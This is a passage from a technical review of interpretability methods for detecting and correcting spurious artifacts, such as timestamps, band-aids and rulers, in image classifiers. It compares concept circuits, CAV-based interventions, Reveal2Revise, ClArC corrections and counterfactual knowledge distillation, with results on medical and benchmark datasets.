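S²COPE describes images and does not examine the neurons of a trained network. An auditor can use it to discover that her images contain round markers, but not to determine whether the model she received relies on them.

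### Flagging suspicious connections

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, go a step further and flag suspected artifacts automatically. They do so in Vision Transformers by training a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the network's computation. At any time, only a few of the transcoder's features are active, and each feature serves as a concept. Its weights show how strongly a concept $s$ in one layer feeds into a concept $t$ in a later one. Because unrelated concepts can also have large weights between them, the researchers multiply each weight by how often the two concepts are active together:

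$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0,\;a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}.$$

The resulting network of concepts is called a global concept circuit. To look for artifacts, the method first identifies the concept that most influences the score of a class. It then measures how often each earlier concept is active together with that concept on images of the class from ImageNet and two other datasets. If an earlier concept has a large weight but rarely occurs with the class, the method flags it as a suspected artifact.

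In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". The researchers checked both results against an earlier study of ImageNet by Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), which had found the same artifacts. The researchers did not report how many flagged concepts were harmless, or how many known artifacts the method missed.

A separate test shows that the circuits identify concepts that matter to the network. Chen and colleagues replaced the activations of a class's ten most important concepts with their averages. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered the mean accuracy of the Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet from 0.70 to 0.44, while changing randomly chosen concepts lowered it only to 0.66. This supports the weights but does not show that the flagged concepts are artifacts.

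The researchers also used circuits for individual images to correct a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. Removing background concepts raised its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 0.48 to 0.71. They found these concepts by comparing images with water and land backgrounds, so they had to know the artifact in advance.

Flagging a concept requires no artifact labels, but someone still has to look at the images that activate it and recognise graffiti. The researchers acknowledge this need for human inspection. They also note that their circuits only indirectly capture attention, the part of a Vision Transformer that relates image patches to each other.

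The flagging rule could miss common artifacts. Chen and colleagues treat a concept with a large weight as valid if it often occurs with the class. Band-aids often appear beside benign lesions, so if a network gives them a large weight, the method might label them a valid reason for the diagnosis. Adding images from other datasets can prevent this only if the artifact is rarer there. For skin lesions, the auditor would need benign images from a source that does not use band-aids.

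## From a suspicious concept to proof of reliance

An auditor who recognises a timestamp or a patch of graffiti among a model's relevant concepts still has to find out whether the predictions depend on it. Relevance computed with LRP or Input×Gradient describes how the network arrived at its score for one image. To establish reliance, the auditor also needs the score for the same image without the artifact, which neither method computes.

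### What a relevance score establishes

High relevance establishes that a concept contributed to an image's score under a given attribution rule, but not that the model relies on the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) show in *Reveal to Revise* how much the two can differ. They wrote a short text on 10% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset. In an EfficientNet-B0, the text received 63.9% of the relevance, and accuracy was only 30.2% when every test image carried it. They then fine-tuned the last layer while adding the text's CAV to the activations of all images, so that the text no longer predicted the diagnosis. Accuracy on images with the text rose to 79.4%, but the text still received 65.6% of the relevance, so someone who checked only the heatmaps would have thought the correction had failed.

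Redundancy is one reason why the two can differ. Suppose two neurons respond to a band-aid, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and either is enough for the full score:

$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-a_1-a_2).$$

When both activations are 1, the score is 1. A small change in either has no effect, so Input×Gradient gives both neurons a relevance of 0. Switching off either neuron also leaves the score at 1, but removing the band-aid from the picture switches off both, and the score drops to 0. Conversely, a band-aid can receive a large share of the relevance even if the lesion alone would have led to the same predicted class.

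The attribution rule also matters. In the earlier example, a colour neuron and a texture neuron fed a band-aid neuron, and the basic LRP rule gave them relevances of 4.5 and −1.5. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives them 3 and 0. Each rule is right about only one of the neurons. Switching off the colour neuron lowers the score by 3, which matches the positive-only rule, while switching off the texture neuron raises it by 1.5, which matches the basic rule.

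Finally, the auditor may misread the concept. *Reveal to Revise* includes a model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, and one of its concepts responded to the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. The images show all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand, and the model could estimate age from the letter's size but not from its presence alone. An auditor who pasted an "L" of one fixed size into every image would not be testing whether the model uses the letter's size.

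Example images can mislead in a similar way. In the 2025 medical study by Pahde and colleagues, all the example images of one endoscopy prototype showed an insertion tube, but none of the prototype's associated concepts related to tubes.

### Testing for reliance

The weakest of the usual tests compares accuracy on images with and without the artifact. It requires only artifact labels, but the two groups can differ in other ways. The images with band-aids, for example, were easier even for a network trained on images without band-aids. The result is also noisy when groups are small, since one more error in a group of ten images lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

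Switching the concept off inside the network is a real intervention. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the artifact's CAV, scaled to a length of 1, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^-$ is the average activation of images without the artifact, the auditor replaces the activations $\mathbf{a}$ with

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}^-).$$

Every image then has as much of the concept as an average clean image, but the direction may also represent other features. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two classes of computer-generated birds. They added a green box to a third of the class 0 images and relabelled these as class 1.

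Switching off the box's direction in a ResNet18 raised accuracy on images with a box from 12.1% to 100%, but this rise alone does not prove that the network relied on the box. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, because the direction also carried features of class 1, and the altered network often mistook class 1 birds for class 0. Since the boxes were on class 0 birds, this shift toward class 0 would by itself have produced many correct answers. In a VGG16, the same intervention failed to remove the box's effect, and accuracy on images with a box fell from 27.3% to 0%. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this drop that the network did not use the box.

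Changing the image avoids assumptions about directions. A generative model can alter an image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction flips. If the new image shows the same face with a fainter copyright tag, the tag made the difference, and the auditor did not need to name the artifact first. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) adds that such images can expose reliance on an object's size or on a missing feature, which heatmaps can overlook.

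Some counterfactual generators tend to change features that cover few pixels, and others often fail to flip the classifier's prediction. Generators may also flip it by adding noise too faint for a person to see. If several features change together, the auditor cannot tell which one affected the prediction.

The strongest evidence usually comes from adding a known artifact to clean images or removing it from images that contain it, since this is how we defined reliance. Repeating the test over many images gives a rate, such as the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. The main danger is that a pasted object can hide part of the subject. The green box covered much of a bird's beak in one image, and a pasted band-aid can cover part of a lesion. The object may also change a network's output just because it is unfamiliar. To check for both problems, the auditor can paste a neutral patch of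 the same size in the same place, or repeat the test on a network trained without the artifact. Removing an artifact hides nothing, but the auditor has to fill the gap without leaving a trace.

### From a few flagged images to a mask

In Reveal2Revise, the framework from the 2023 paper, the user finds a suspected artifact, builds a representation of it, corrects the model and tests it again, repeating these steps until no further artifact turns up. In their 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues added tools that reduce the labelling work and applied the framework to the four medical datasets from the PCX audits: 25,331 skin-lesion images (ISIC 2019), 10,662 endoscopy images (HyperKvasir), 28,878 chest X-rays (CheXpert) and 21,837 electrocardiograms with labels for 23 heart conditions (PTB-XL).

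They searched for artifacts with SpRAy, PCX and a method that groups neurons instead of images. The third method compares the neurons' relevances across all images of a class and places neurons with similar patterns close together, so neurons that respond to an artifact may form a separate group. The table shows what each method found.

| Artifact | Model | SpRAy on latent relevances | Grouping of neurons | PCX |
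|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (planted) | ResNet50 | Outlier cluster | Coherent group | Prototype |
| Black circle (planted) | ResNet50 | Outlier cluster | Outlier group | Prototype |
| Brightness (planted) | VGG16 | Outlier cluster | Not found | Prototype |
| Brightness (planted) | Vision Transformer | Clear cluster | Not found | Prototype |
| Noise in electrocardiograms (planted) | XResNet1d50 | Coherent group, not an outlier | Outlier group | Prototype |
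| Insertion tube | VGG16 | Coherent group, not an outlier | Coherent group | Prototype |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | Outlier cluster | Outlier group | No clear prototype |
| Band-aid, ruler, light reflection | ResNet50 | Outlier clusters | Outlier groups | Not reported |

The timestamp in the endoscopy ResNet50 is a good example of the remaining steps. The auditor starts with the few images that a detection method has flagged and estimates a CAV $\mathbf{h}$ from them. She then ranks all the other images by their bias score,

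$$s(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}).$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and an image has activations of (2, 3), its score is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. An annotator checks the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label yet and corrects the labels where necessary. The auditor re-estimates the CAV from the corrected labels, and the two steps alternate until the labels stop changing. In the skin and X-ray data, some of the highest-scoring images without an artifact label contained a ruler or a pacemaker.

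Pahde and colleagues measured how well the ranking works by its average precision, which is 1 if all images with the artifact come before all images without it. The table compares CAVs with the best single neuron in the third of the ResNet50's four blocks of layers.

| Artifact | CAV | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
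| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The layer matters a lot. In the fourth block, a single neuron reached 0.95 for pacemakers, while the CAV reached only 0.77. The researchers also seem to have estimated these CAVs from complete sets of labels, so the results do not show how well a first CAV estimated from a few flagged images would work.

The next step is to locate the timestamp in each image. The auditor runs LRP backwards from the layer of the CAV, with starting relevances of

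$$\mathbf{R}=\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})\circ\mathbf{h},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the small example, these are 1.2 and 2.4, which add up to the bias score. The heatmap therefore shows which pixels made the image score high for "timestamp", whether or not they influenced the diagnosis. A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask.

For CAVs from the third block, 74% of the heatmap's relevance fell on the timestamp, and the computed and true masks overlapped on 65% of their combined area. For the black circle, this overlap never exceeded 16%, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge, while the true mask covers the whole dark area.

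### Correcting the model and testing it again

Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) fine-tunes the model with a penalty on the gradient of the prediction at the pixels inside the mask. RR-ClArC applies the same idea inside the network and needs no mask. Its penalty is the square of the derivative that TCAV uses,

$$\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}f\cdot\mathbf{h}\big)^2,$$

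where $f$ is the model's output. P-ClArC switches off the CAV's direction in every image without any training, as in the bird experiment. Its reactive version does this only when a condition holds, for example when the CAV indicates that the artifact is present.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every image contains the artifact. The uncorrected models were trained further without a penalty, so their results differ slightly from those of the original models. RRR used the true masks here. The researchers did not apply it to the brightness artifact, which has no outline.

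| Artifact | Model | Uncorrected | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Timestamp | Vision Transformer | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
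| Black circle | VGG16 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| Black circle | ResNet50 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 |
| Black circle | Vision Transformer | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.83 / 0.53 | – | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Brightness | ResNet50 | 0.81 / 0.44 | – | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
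| Brightness | Vision Transformer | 0.80 / 0.25 | – | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Noise | XResNet1d50 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

RR-ClArC almost closed the gap between the two test sets for the timestamp in the ResNet50. It did this by changing how the model responds to one direction, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.97. This result is further evidence that the timestamp had caused the errors.

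The masks from the localisation step were often good enough for RRR. For the black circle in the VGG16, they gave the same accuracy as the true masks (0.73), although the two kinds of mask overlapped little. The network had probably used only the circle's edge. For the timestamps in the ResNet50, the computed masks gave somewhat lower accuracy than the true ones (0.76, compared with 0.82).

The Vision Transformer results show that a smaller derivative does not prove that a correction worked. In the endoscopy model, RR-ClArC lowered the average sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV from 0.45 to 0.00, yet accuracy on images with timestamps stayed at 0.42. An auditor who repeated only the TCAV-style test would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

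Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. The noise in the electrocardiograms barely changed accuracy, presumably because it is averaged over all 23 conditions. But the false positive rate for the affected condition fell from 0.43 before correction to 0.09 with RR-ClArC and 0.02 with P-ClArC.

In 2023, Pahde and colleagues ran the loop three times on one VGG16 to correct its use of skin markers, band-aids and rulers. They kept the penalties from earlier rounds so that the model would not start using those artifacts again. The band-aids' share of the relevance fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, but accuracy on images with pasted band-aids rose only from 71.5% to 74.5%. The first round, which targeted skin markers, had already lowered the band-aids' share to 35.0%, so the network may use some of the same features to represent both artifacts.

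### When a concept is valid for one class only

Entanglement is one possible reason that P-ClArC often lowered accuracy on clean images. Another is that a concept can be an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, riding photographs often show striped hurdles, which a model should not use to recognise a horse, but stripes are valid evidence for a zebra. If the user suppresses the stripe concept for every image, the model may no longer be able to tell horses from zebras.

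The researchers therefore proposed corrections that apply only under certain conditions, such as when the model predicts a class known to go with the artifact. In one test with ten classes of artificial birds, ten background objects appeared only with class 0. Switching off the directions for all ten objects in every image lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. When they were switched off only for images the model assigned to class 0, accuracy stayed at 93.3%. On skin lesions with naturally occurring artifacts, the corresponding accuracies were 83.3% before correction, 61.0% with the directions switched off in every image, and 83.3% with the class condition.

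For the ResNet18 with the green box, the class condition did not help, and clean accuracy remained at 40.1%. The box's direction also carried valid features of class 1, the class that triggered the correction. Applying the correction only when the image contained a box raised clean accuracy to 97.6%.

The same reasoning applies when the auditor searches for affected images. The bias score $\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$ depends only on activations, so it is the same for every class. Relevance is specific to a class, so she can accept stripes as evidence for "zebra" but question them as evidence for "horse".

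Pahde and colleagues describe a version of the score that uses such relevances. With $\mathbf{r}_c(\mathbf{x})$ as the relevances for class $c$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$ as a direction estimated from relevances, it is

$$s_c(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{h}_c^\top\mathbf{r}_c(\mathbf{x}).$$

Their retrieval results all use activations, so it is unclear how well this version works in practice. PCX has the same advantage because it also computes relevances separately for each class. In the skin-lesion ResNet50, the same ruler neurons contributed to predictions of melanoma and of benign keratosis, a harmless growth. The neurons' activations alone would not show which diagnosis a ruler supported.

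### Correction with generated counterexamples

Reveal2Revise requires someone to identify the artifact and label images that contain it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), starts from generated images instead. In Bender and colleagues' October 2025 version, a generative model changes each training image slightly until the classifier predicts another class. A teacher then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

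Suppose only the copyright tag in an image has changed, but the classifier now calls the smiling person serious. The teacher rejects the flip, and the changed image goes into the training data with its old label, "smiling". The flip shows that the classifier relied on the tag, and the added image counteracts that reliance in training. After retraining, the process repeats. The share of flips that the teacher accepts on validation images indicates which version of the model to keep.

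The researchers used the same kinds of data as Delzer and Bender later did: squares, two tasks with celebrity faces, cancer images from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The follicle set has 1,507 images. Most of the primordial follicles are small and most of the growing ones are large, with only 155 large primordial and 117 small growing follicles. For the other tasks, they used 1,000 images with a very strong correlation between artifact and label.

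The table shows the average percent accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the artifact). Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer and gives rare groups more weight.

| Task | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
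| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks. Bender and colleagues point out that the other correction methods in the table had perfect group labels, while CFKD had none. But CFKD had an advantage too, because its teacher in most experiments was a second network that the researchers had trained on data without the artificial correlation. An auditor with such a network would hardly need to repair the faulty one. A human teacher also improved the model on the squares, though the researchers tested this with a weaker correlation. They acknowledge that judging thousands of image pairs by hand would be impractical. Delzer and Bender, who both worked on CFKD, also found that it usually did best in their 2026 comparison.

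CFKD also depends heavily on the image generator. The results in the table come from a recent one called SCE. With three older generators, average group accuracy on the cancer images was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than the uncorrected model's 55.3%. On the squares, two of the three gave no improvement and the third reached 88.1%.

With a good generator, CFKD can work even when the artifact and the label always occur together, a case where Deep Feature Reweighting and RR-ClArC can't be used. The skin-lesion data are similar, because they contain no malignant lesion with a band-aid. CFKD could generate the missing images, but someone would still have to judge whether a generated lesion is malignant, which is harder than judging whether a face is smiling.
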